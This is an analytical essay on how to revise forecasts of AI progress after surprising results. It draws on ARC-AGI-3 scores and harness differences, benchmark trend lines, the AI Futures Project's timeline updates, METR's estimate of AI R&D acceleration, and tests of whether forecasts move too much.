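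He makes a similar argument about the 11 September 2001 attacks. Analysts could have studied earlier attacks, concluded that an enormous one would happen perhaps once in fifty years, and prepared for it. They would then have had little to revise when it came. He also describes two scandals that affected effective altruism, the charitable movement he belongs to. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, people concluded that companies need strong boards and that critics should speak up early about a deceptive chief executive. After OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman, they concluded the opposite on both points. Someone who learned as much as possible from each event would have replaced one mistake with the opposite one.

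*Against Recent Events*, on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, goes further and denies that recent events are "decent evidence for anything". This is too strong as a general rule, because the surprising result in the table is a recent event and justifies a change of 16 points. The rule works better as a warning about events that commentators have picked to support a position.

Alexander himself lists several exceptions. An event may remind people to include years of data they had neglected, or expose a deeper flaw in their model. Some events seemed so unlikely that a single occurrence requires a large change. Others reveal how the world works, rather than being draws from a distribution. His example is a spouse who is unfaithful at the first opportunity. He also thinks dramatic events help organise a political response, whatever they add to knowledge, because everyone who wanted action can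 see that others are paying attention.

Many AI results belong among these exceptions. A pandemic in one decade doesn't settle whether there will be another in the next, but a laboratory that has built a model able to solve a type of problem can usually run it again the next day. A first success can therefore settle whether AI has an ability. Alexander's argument applies better to inferring the answer to a broader question from that ability, since forecasters should already have allowed for some striking successes. His argument also assumes that people start with a considered forecast, and many do not.

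In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander applies the same arithmetic to events that do not happen. Suppose that under one theory, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike, and under another there is no such chance. If both theories start at 50%, three deliveries without a strike lower the first only to 48.5%. With a 90% chance per delivery instead of 2%, it would fall to about 0.1%. He uses this to defend people who warned about successive sizes of AI model that turned out to be safe. A warning about a small risk loses little credibility when nothing happens. But someone who said that the next model would probably be dangerous cannot use this defence.

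### When the right hypothesis is missing

The strongest reason to revise a forecast heavily after one event is that the event may show that none of the forecaster's hypotheses was right. Bayes' rule can't make this correction, because it only redistributes weight among the hypotheses already listed.

*Update more slowly!* gives the example of a woman who claims to be psychic and correctly predicts three coin tosses, all heads. Luck would produce this one time in eight, so an observer who considers only luck and psychic powers has to raise the odds of psychic powers eightfold. But she may be cheating by using a two-headed coin, practising her throw or swapping the coin as it lands. A commenter on the post points out that the tosses are evidence against luck but don't help distinguish cheating from psychic powers. Another reader admits to the related mistake of comparing hypotheses with each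 other without noticing that all of them made the evidence unlikely.

The surprising result in the table should prompt this suspicion, since the forecaster had given it only a 5.5% chance overall. Suppose they had kept 2% for a third hypothesis, "very fast", and divided the rest equally between fast and slow. If progress is very fast, the result had a 90% chance, and the target question has a 95% chance of resolving yes. The initial forecast is then 41%. The result raises the probability of very fast progress from 2% to 25% and the forecast to 66%, which is above the 60% limit that no number of such results could pass with only fast and slow. A second result with the same probabilities, independent of the first under each hypothesis, would raise the forecast to 87%.

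Adding a missing hypothesis can also lower the forecast. Suppose the third hypothesis is "narrow" progress, in which AI does extremely well on tests and formal problems but improves slowly elsewhere. Under it, the result again has a 90% chance, but the target question has only a 15% chance. The first surprise then raises the forecast from just under 40% to 46%, and the second lowers it to 25%. The same two achievements can therefore justify a forecast of 87% or 25%, depending on which hypothesis the forecaster had left out.

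The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, made an objection of this kind before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he accused people who drew sweeping conclusions from the model's early successes of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Further successes of the same kind would not answer him, because we would expect them whether progress was very fast or narrow. Results on ordinary, open-ended work would do more to show which it was.

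Forecasters could reserve some weight for an unspecified "other" hypothesis. *Update more slowly!* calls this critical but tricky, because such a hypothesis can explain anything and becomes more plausible over time than every specific alternative. It also gives no probability for the target question, so forecasters have to make it specific before it can change the forecast. A hypothesis invented after the event is designed to fit that event perfectly, so forecasters have to estimate how much weight the hypothesis would have deserved beforehand.

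The organisers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark made such a revision. The benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover both the rules and the goal, and their score depends on how many actions they take compared with a human. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers say that before the launch they expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. GPT-6 Astra instead used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The organisers now think that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. The result overturned their assumption that efficiency would lag behind success, rather than just changing a probability based on it. They still do not regard the result as proof of general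 intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Selective announcements and repeated attempts

A public announcement usually gives a forecaster less information than learning whether a particular model passed a particular test, because the laboratory decides what to announce. The launch text for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlighted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no result for GDPval, a test of economically useful work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the release of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He observed that OpenAI had chosen the most prominent charts partly for how good they made its models look, though readers could click through to the others.

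Early reactions can be selective too. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts got to try the model before its release and sceptics did not. None of this makes the ARC-AGI-3 score false, since the benchmark's organisers measured it themselves. But OpenAI would probably have had some excellent score to advertise whether progress was fast or slow.

The number of attempts behind a success can matter even more. Suppose a laboratory's model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a set of open problems if progress is fast, and a 5% chance if it is slow. If the laboratory names one problem in advance and the model solves it, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the forecast rises from 40% to 52%. If instead the model tries twenty problems and the laboratory announces only that it solved one, the chance of at least one success is 99% if progress is fast and 64% if it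 is slow. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, so the forecast rises only to 44%.

If the laboratory then reveals that the other nineteen attempts failed, the forecast should fall to 25%, well below where it started, because fast progress would have produced about four successes in twenty attempts and slow progress about one. Four successes would instead have raised the forecast to 58%. A full record of attempts can therefore be much stronger evidence, for or against fast progress, than a success reported on its own.

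Benchmark scores have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that scores from repeated runs of unchanged systems on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles, had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of twenty runs will on average be about 3.6 points above the system's typical score. This estimate comes from one group of small models, and the variation may differ for others. This variation matters most in contests with many entries. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that teams submitted 98,208 entries to that year's two ARC competitions.

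Reporting the best of several runs made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%. It was the highest of six scores at different levels of reasoning effort, but the lowest was 96.7%. Another of the model's advertised scores deserves more care. In his generally favourable notes on the release, the software developer Simon Willison mentions a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled software. A model with only a 70% chance of success on each attempt could reach that figure if the attempts on each task are independent.

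A forecaster may also doubt that a result is genuine, for example because the answers may have been in the model's training data. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the surprising result in the table is real, and thinks the model would otherwise have failed. The new forecast is then 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 39%, or about 53%. The more unlikely the achievement seemed beforehand, the more the forecaster should doubt the result. Alexander notes that one eyewitness is enough to establish that a yellow car went past, but not that a flying saucer did.

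Finally, a laboratory has usually had an ability for some time before the public hears of it. OpenAI said in its launch text that GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Someone who had revised a forecast because of those proofs should not count the same ability again on launch day. A constant delay does no harm, because forecasters can learn to expect announcements a few months after the work. But if laboratories start publishing sooner, announcements will bunch together and progress will look faster than it is. Longer delays would have the opposite effect.

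### One model, two scores

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. According to Faisal, the same model scored 70.3% on the benchmark's standard setup. The difference came from the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The harness used for the 100% score, which ARC Prize calls a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

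If the "high score" in the worked case had meant at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3, with no setup specified, the adapted run would count as a success and raise the forecast to 47%, while the standard run would count as a failure and lower it to 30%. The setup also changes which model is ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness with 81.2%, but its best score in ARC Prize's results table is 97.72%, below OpenAI's 100%.

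OpenAI had drawn attention to the effect in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Preserving the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The setup was partly responsible for the 7.8% that the essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had called "scandalous", so a poor score can be as misleading as a good one.

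The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers defend the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies. OpenAI replies that its own products use the two settings, so those scores are closer to what customers get. Both arguments are reasonable. The adapted score is more relevant to a forecast of what people will soon be able to do with AI products. To measure progress from one model to the next, a forecaster needs scores for both models from the same setup.

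The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to the publicity around GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% because the same model scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Comparing 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the improvement, but the headline understates it. On the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, which is still very fast progress.

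Engineering can also raise the score of a weaker model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system around a freely available model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access, and reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents recorded the rules they had confirmed or ruled out in files they could consult later. Frieder credits the score to many such choices together rather than to any one component. The result is good evidence of what existing models can do with enough engineering around them, but weaker evidence that the models themselves have improved.

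The test questions can differ too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition (2026)* separates contest entries, which ran offline for nine hours on hidden games, from developers' self-reported scores on public games with no time limit. Developers can study the public games and tune their systems to them, so a high score there is less surprising whichever hypothesis is true.

### Two laboratories with the same feat

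Claude Fable 5.2 reached its 97.72% on 9 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% the next day, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on 17 November. Three companies scored above 97% within nine days, but these results probably shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence for fast progress.

Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios only if the results are independent once the pace of progress is known. Suppose two laboratories each have an 80% chance of success if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. If their results are independent in this sense, two successes give a ratio of 2 × 2 = 4 and raise the forecast from 40% to 52%. But if, once one laboratory has succeeded, the other has a 95% chance under fast progress and a 90% chance under slow progress, the second success has a ratio of only 95/90, or about 1.06. It raises the forecast from 46.7% to 47.1%.

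Results from leading laboratories are probably dependent in this way. The laboratories use similar methods and hardware, and often aim at the same tests. *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)* reports that four of them gave scores on ARC benchmarks when they released models in 2025. When one laboratory succeeds, the others also learn what is possible and where to spend their effort. If the test is easier than its designers thought, or its answers have leaked, every laboratory benefits at once.

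Models from different laboratories fail for similar reasons. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The organisers examined 160 games and found that the same three kinds of error explained both scores, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. A forecaster who counted the scores as two separate signs of slow progress would have been too confident that the games would remain difficult, and by September GPT-6 Astra had almost solved them.

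So by November another high score was likely whether progress was fast or slow, and the three announcements together deserved little more weight than one. A second laboratory's success should move a forecast more when people doubt the first result, because it makes a mistake, a lucky run or a trick specific to one company much less likely. The forecaster who was 80% sure that the surprising result was real, and so stood at 53%, could move close to 56% after an independent team matched it. A larger change would require a result that did not depend on the same methods and the same test.

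## Forecasts built on a trend in AI progress

Many forecasters fit a line to several years of AI measurements and extend it to the level at which they expect an event to happen, rather than judging each result separately. A common choice of measurement is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Another is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

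Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best models of the older kind gained only 6 points a year. Time horizons grow exponentially, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where the trend is a straight line, and report its slope as a doubling time.

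A forecast built on a trend already assumes that new records will keep coming, so only a difference between the observed and predicted values is a reason to revise it. If the trend predicts that the best score will rise 7 points in six months, and it does, the forecast should stay the same, however impressive the new model looks.

A forecaster may have expected progress to depart from the old trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) reported in August 2025 that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for much faster progress, which might have taken the 50% time horizon to eight hours by then. Anyone who had built those arguments into a forecast should have moved it towards later dates, even though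 progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate.

### How much of the gap to believe

A gap can mean that the trend is steeper than the forecaster thought, or only that the measurement was off. The standard correction splits the difference:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observed − predicted)

gain = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance is the square of the forecaster's uncertainty about the predicted value, and the noise variance is the square of the typical error in the observation. If the uncertainty and the error both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives exactly this result.

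Suppose a forecaster believes that the index rises by 14 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4. Over six months that is 7 ± 2 points. The best score then rises by 10, and the noise in that figure is ± 4. The gain is

2² / (2² + 4²) = 4/20 = 0.2

The observed rise is 3 points more than predicted, so the six-month estimate rises from 7 to 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.6 points, or 15.2 points a year. Doubling the latest result would give 20 points a year. An easy mistake is to combine the yearly uncertainty of ± 4 with the six-month noise of ± 4, which gives a gain of 0.5 and an estimate of 17 points a year.

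The updated estimate depends heavily on the noise. The same result would raise it to 18.8 points a year with noise of ± 1, but only to about 14.4 with noise of ± 8. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. A rise is the difference between two scores, so if both have errors of that size and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the rise is about 2.8. Release dates add more noise, because the best score changes only when a laboratory launches a model, and a launch can fall just before or just after the end of the six months.

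Time horizon measurements have become especially noisy. METR has trouble finding tasks hard enough for the latest models, and its interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was extremely wide. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying, "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there". The problem persisted in November, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Noisier measurements deserve less weight, so forecasters should react less to each new time horizon than they did a year or two ago.

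The formula also makes the forecaster more certain after every reading, even a surprising one. In the example, the uncertainty about the yearly rise falls from ± 4 to ± 3.6. After four half-yearly readings, the gain for the next one would be only 0.11. This growing certainty is correct if the true slope never changes. A forecaster who thinks it might change has to add some uncertainty back each time, which stops the gain from shrinking towards zero.

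### One high point or a new slope

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November 2026, above what the earlier trend predicted. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 five months before. At 14 points a year, the best score should have reached about 168.4. With the uncertainties from the example, the formula would raise the estimated trend from 14 points a year to about 16.

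That is a compromise between three explanations with very different consequences. The high score may be a lucky measurement. It may be a real but one-off jump, for example because the company trained a much larger model, after which progress continues at the old pace. Or the pace may have changed in June, in which case the index has been rising by about 27 points a year since then. The table projects the index under each explanation, using 190 points as an arbitrary target.

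| Explanation of the score of 174 | Best score in November 2027 | Index reaches 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 182 | May 2028 |
| One-off jump | 188 | End of 2027 |
| New slope | 201 | June 2027 |

A one-time jump brings the target date forward by about five months here. A new slope brings it forward by almost a year, and the difference grows for more distant targets. One point can't distinguish the two, because both lines pass through it. The next six months should bring a gain of about 7 points after a jump and about 14 on a new slope. With noise of ±4, a gain of 14 would be roughly four times as likely on a new slope as after a jump, which is useful evidence but not conclusive.

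Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such changes on a longer record. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, used each to predict later scores, and repeated this as the data grew. It compared the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months, which guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits the past well but forecasts badly. On the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought both a jump and a slope two to three times as steep.

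The test did not determine the exact rate, because several other accelerating curves performed nearly as well. A fourth measure, from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where laboratories can check answers automatically and train on them. A forecaster who uses these trends to predict when AI will match experts at most tasks is therefore assuming that other tasks will follow the same trends.

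The growth rate of a total can also change while the growth rates of its parts stay constant. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it was growing. If both companies kept to their own trends, the total's growth rate would level off near tenfold a year, whereas someone who extrapolated the acceleration would expect it to keep rising.

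### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project gives reasons for each change in its forecasts. At first, the forecasts moved to later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025, and by early 2026 his median for a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder, was late 2029. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His colleague Eli Lifland's median had gone from 2030 for a slightly harder milestone to early 2032 for the Automated Coder.

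These later dates followed the publication of a new forecasting model, so they don't show how disappointing 2025 was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did find, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that progress was slower than in their scenario. The dates then began to move earlier.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
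| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

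The largest change in April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was to the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5, for several reasons. METR's revised set of tasks showed a faster trend. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. The authors had also re-examined the older data points and concluded that these already implied faster doubling.

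Models that stay on a trend don't surprise someone who expects that trend to continue. These models were a surprise because the forecast assumed that the time horizon would double every 5.5 months, which was slower than the trend. At that rate, the time horizon grows about 2.1-fold in half a year, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every 4 months.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This may be justified if the model was more useful than its time horizon suggested. But the model was also a data point for the faster trend, so there is some risk of counting it twice.

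A simplified calculation shows how much each change might matter. Suppose the 80% time horizon starts at one hour, doubles at a constant rate, and a year has 2,000 working hours. Three years is then about 12.6 doublings away, or 69 months at the old rate. Cutting the doubling time to 4 months brings this down to 50 months, and lowering the requirement to one year brings it down to 44. In the opposite order, the lower requirement saves 9 months instead of 6, and the faster doubling saves 16 instead of 19. So there is no unique answer to how much of a revision each change caused. (The authors' dates are earlier than these because their model lets doublings speed up.)

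In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their medians by only about half a year in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they changed their method a great deal. They doubted that any particular time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and gave uplift the most weight.

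The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while Kokotajlo took 1.04 as a rough lower bound from a METR study. With the other numbers unchanged, these values give September 2027 and spring 2030, respectively.

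Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues admit in their August update that they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

The August update also made clear that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some authors had already been assuming this. For the others, part of any shift to earlier dates comes from adopting this assumption.

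The biggest revision came in November, within a week of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which suggests that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

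*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the same figure of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's model. In the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave a later date, because it implied slower growth. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027.

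Selecting the futures that match METR's figure of 1.7 treats that figure as almost exact, with a gain close to 1. Suppose a forecaster had expected a speed-up of 1.25 ± 0.25, which implies a probability of just under 4% for 1.7 or more, and thinks METR's figure has an error of ± 0.35. The gain is then 0.34, and the forecaster's estimate rises to 1.4. A prior with a longer tail of high values would justify a larger move. So would confidence in METR's judgement, since its staff saw more than they could publish. But METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have limited means of checking that judgement.

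The public evidence is also consistent with other explanations. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate falls to 1.4 times the old pace when METR includes models from all developers. Much of the rise at Anthropic could also be a single jump from the introduction of Mythos, a larger family of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models' scores alone could fit a single jump, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well.

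The blogger nostalgebraist accepts the new slope but questions its cause. In a comment on METR's report, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, he points out that the slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed constant. Anthropic's scores had no similar break until late 2025. Perhaps the training methods behind reasoning models took effect later at Anthropic. If so, its progress may continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

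If AI caused the faster progress, more acceleration is likely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling in the pace of overall progress and works out how much faster researchers must be working. If computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't speed up, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, and better models would speed them up again. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. The calculation shows how much depends on METR's guess of 80%, which the slope alone cannot confirm.

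### Changing a forecast without news

Part of the April revision came from reanalyzing old data. Correcting an old mistake in this way is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, and it can justify a large change to a forecast even on a day with no new evidence.

But forecasters should count a correction only once. If they shorten the doubling time after studying old data, they have already accounted for recent models coming out above the previous trend line, so they should compare the next result with the new line.

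Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major update on METR's report had previously made a mistake. One surprise doesn't prove this, but he has a stronger argument that, by his account, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier, and he himself needed only a minor update in November because he had already made the major ones. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues also treat the surprise as a fault in the model and look for the cause, but reach no firm conclusion. Their revision was therefore partly a response to METR's data and partly a correction they could have started earlier.

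When a forecast changes, readers often see only the old and new dates. To find out what moved it, they also need the date the old method gives with the new data and the date the new method gives with the old data. The AI Futures Project's website partly meets this need by letting visitors enter their own values. They can restore an old assumption, such as the three-year requirement, and see how far the date moves.

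## Measuring whether a forecast moves too much or too little

Judging whether someone reacted correctly to a result normally requires knowing the right likelihood ratio, which is what people disagree about. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a way to check a record of forecasts without it. The method starts from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. A forecaster who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% without getting closer to an answer is probably reacting to noise.

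### The test

Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. A rise from 50% to 80% contributes 0.3² = 0.09. Squaring makes one ten-point change count as much as a hundred one-point changes. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To prove this, let p be today's forecast and q the next one. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

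(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

When we multiply this out, the q² terms cancel and the rest factorises into

(2p − 1)(p − q)

The first factor is a fixed number because we know today's forecast. By conservation of expected evidence, q equals p on average, so the second factor averages zero, and therefore the product does too. The same holds at every later step, so adding up the steps gives the result for any period.

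For example, the forecaster who was waiting for a laboratory's result starts at 20%, and the result has a 36% chance of arriving. If it arrives, the forecast rises to 33%, movement is 0.018 and uncertainty grows by 0.062. If it doesn't, the forecast drops to 12.5%, movement is 0.006 and uncertainty falls by 0.051. Movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.01 when the two outcomes are weighted by their chances.

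The factorised form also shows which mistakes the test can find. Movement is too high when forecasts tend to return towards 50%, as they do after an overreaction, and too low when they tend to move away from 50%, as is typical when people underreact. For example, if a market prices events at 70% but they happen 80% of the time, the average movement at resolution is 0.17, while uncertainty falls by 0.21.

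The test can't detect some other mistakes. A step that starts at exactly 50% always passes, no matter where the forecast moves. A forecaster who never notices some of the evidence also passes, because their forecasts are still correct given what they know.

### Movement over the life of a question

Uncertainty is zero once a question resolves, so the total expected movement equals the starting value of p(1 − p). For a question that starts at 50%, that is 0.25. One jump to certainty produces this much movement, and so do 25 changes of ten points or 2,500 changes of one point.

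Expected movement is an average over all possible histories, so even a perfect forecast can move much more or less than that in a single history. The perfect forecast for the ten-sided die starts at 65%, so its expected movement is 0.23. If no zero appears, the forecast falls smoothly and total movement is only 0.05. If the first zero comes on the last roll, total movement is 0.85.

Extreme amounts of movement can still be suspicious. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, equivalent to 23 swings of 30 points each. They think the true limit is nearer 1.31. There is no such limit for too little movement, because some correct forecasts nearly always move in small steps. Taken in equal daily steps, the Kyiv forecast's drop from about 40% to 14% produces less than 0.01 of movement, while uncertainty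 falls by 0.12. Either a crowd that is slow to update or an approaching deadline could explain this difference.

### How often a forecast of AI catastrophe should move

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa applies this arithmetic to the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. If the probability starts at 50% and the 2,500 one-point steps are spread evenly over ten years, the forecast should move by a point four or five times a week. Kwa expects fewer steps in practice, because some evidence comes in large pieces and many people don't start at 50%. He still thinks an ideal market price would move by a point in about half of all weeks.

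A commenter called Lawrence replied with the example of a forecaster who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and who learns nothing until the catastrophe happens or the decade ends. If there is no catastrophe, the forecaster's total movement over the decade is less than 0.001. Almost all of the expected movement of 0.25 comes from the possible jump to 100%.

Both patterns satisfy the theorem, so the disagreement is about how evidence on AI risk arrives. The two men later agreed that Lawrence's example almost never describes a well-informed forecaster, who learns something from each new model and each study of its behaviour. Kwa's conclusion would change little if some pieces of evidence were large. If ten-point changes make up half the expected movement, the decade contains 12 or 13 of them, and the other half is enough for 1,250 one-point changes, or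 more than two a week.

The starting forecast matters more than Kwa's headline suggests. Moving by exactly one point in half of all weeks for ten years adds up to 0.026 of movement. That is about a tenth of the expected lifetime movement for someone who starts at 50%, but more than half of it for someone who starts at 5%. At 1%, expected lifetime movement is only 0.0099, so a forecaster who thinks catastrophe is that unlikely should not expect to move by a point very often.

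Another reader of the post noticed that their probability often moved by five points within one to three weeks, and calculated that they should expect only about 100 such changes in ten years. At one change every two weeks, they would reach 100 in less than four years. That pace could be reasonable if most of the evidence arrives in those years, but then they should also be fairly sure of the answer by the end of them. Kwa and Lawrence advise against aiming for any particular number of revisions.

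### Results from forecasters and markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large datasets. The last column shows average movement divided by the average fall in uncertainty, so correct updating gives a value close to 1.

| Source of forecasts | Period | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world politics | 2011–2014 | 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 events | 1.20 |
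| FanGraphs, an algorithm that forecasts baseball games | 2006–2010 | 926,083 forecasts on 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange | 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 prices on 286,257 sporting events | 1.05 |

The volunteers moved their forecasts 20% too much. This seems to be a lasting personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

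Betfair's ratio falls to 1.01 when the smallest trades are excluded. Augenblick and Rabin see a hint that markets dampen individuals' overreactions, but the market data cover sport and the individual forecasts cover politics, so the difference in subject may explain some of the gap.

The test can also detect errors that calibration misses. Someone who remembers only the latest news, and interprets it correctly, will be calibrated, but their forecast will jump with each new item and never settle.

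Betfair's prices move by about the right amount on average, but that average combines two opposite errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) divided more than 20,000 games into short periods. Prices moved too much early on, when a single score reveals little about who will win, and too little near the end, when it reveals a lot. The change from too much to too little came where the typical movement was equivalent to a single change of about 12 percentage points. Options on the S&P 500 share index showed the same pattern, with too much movement until about two weeks before they expired.

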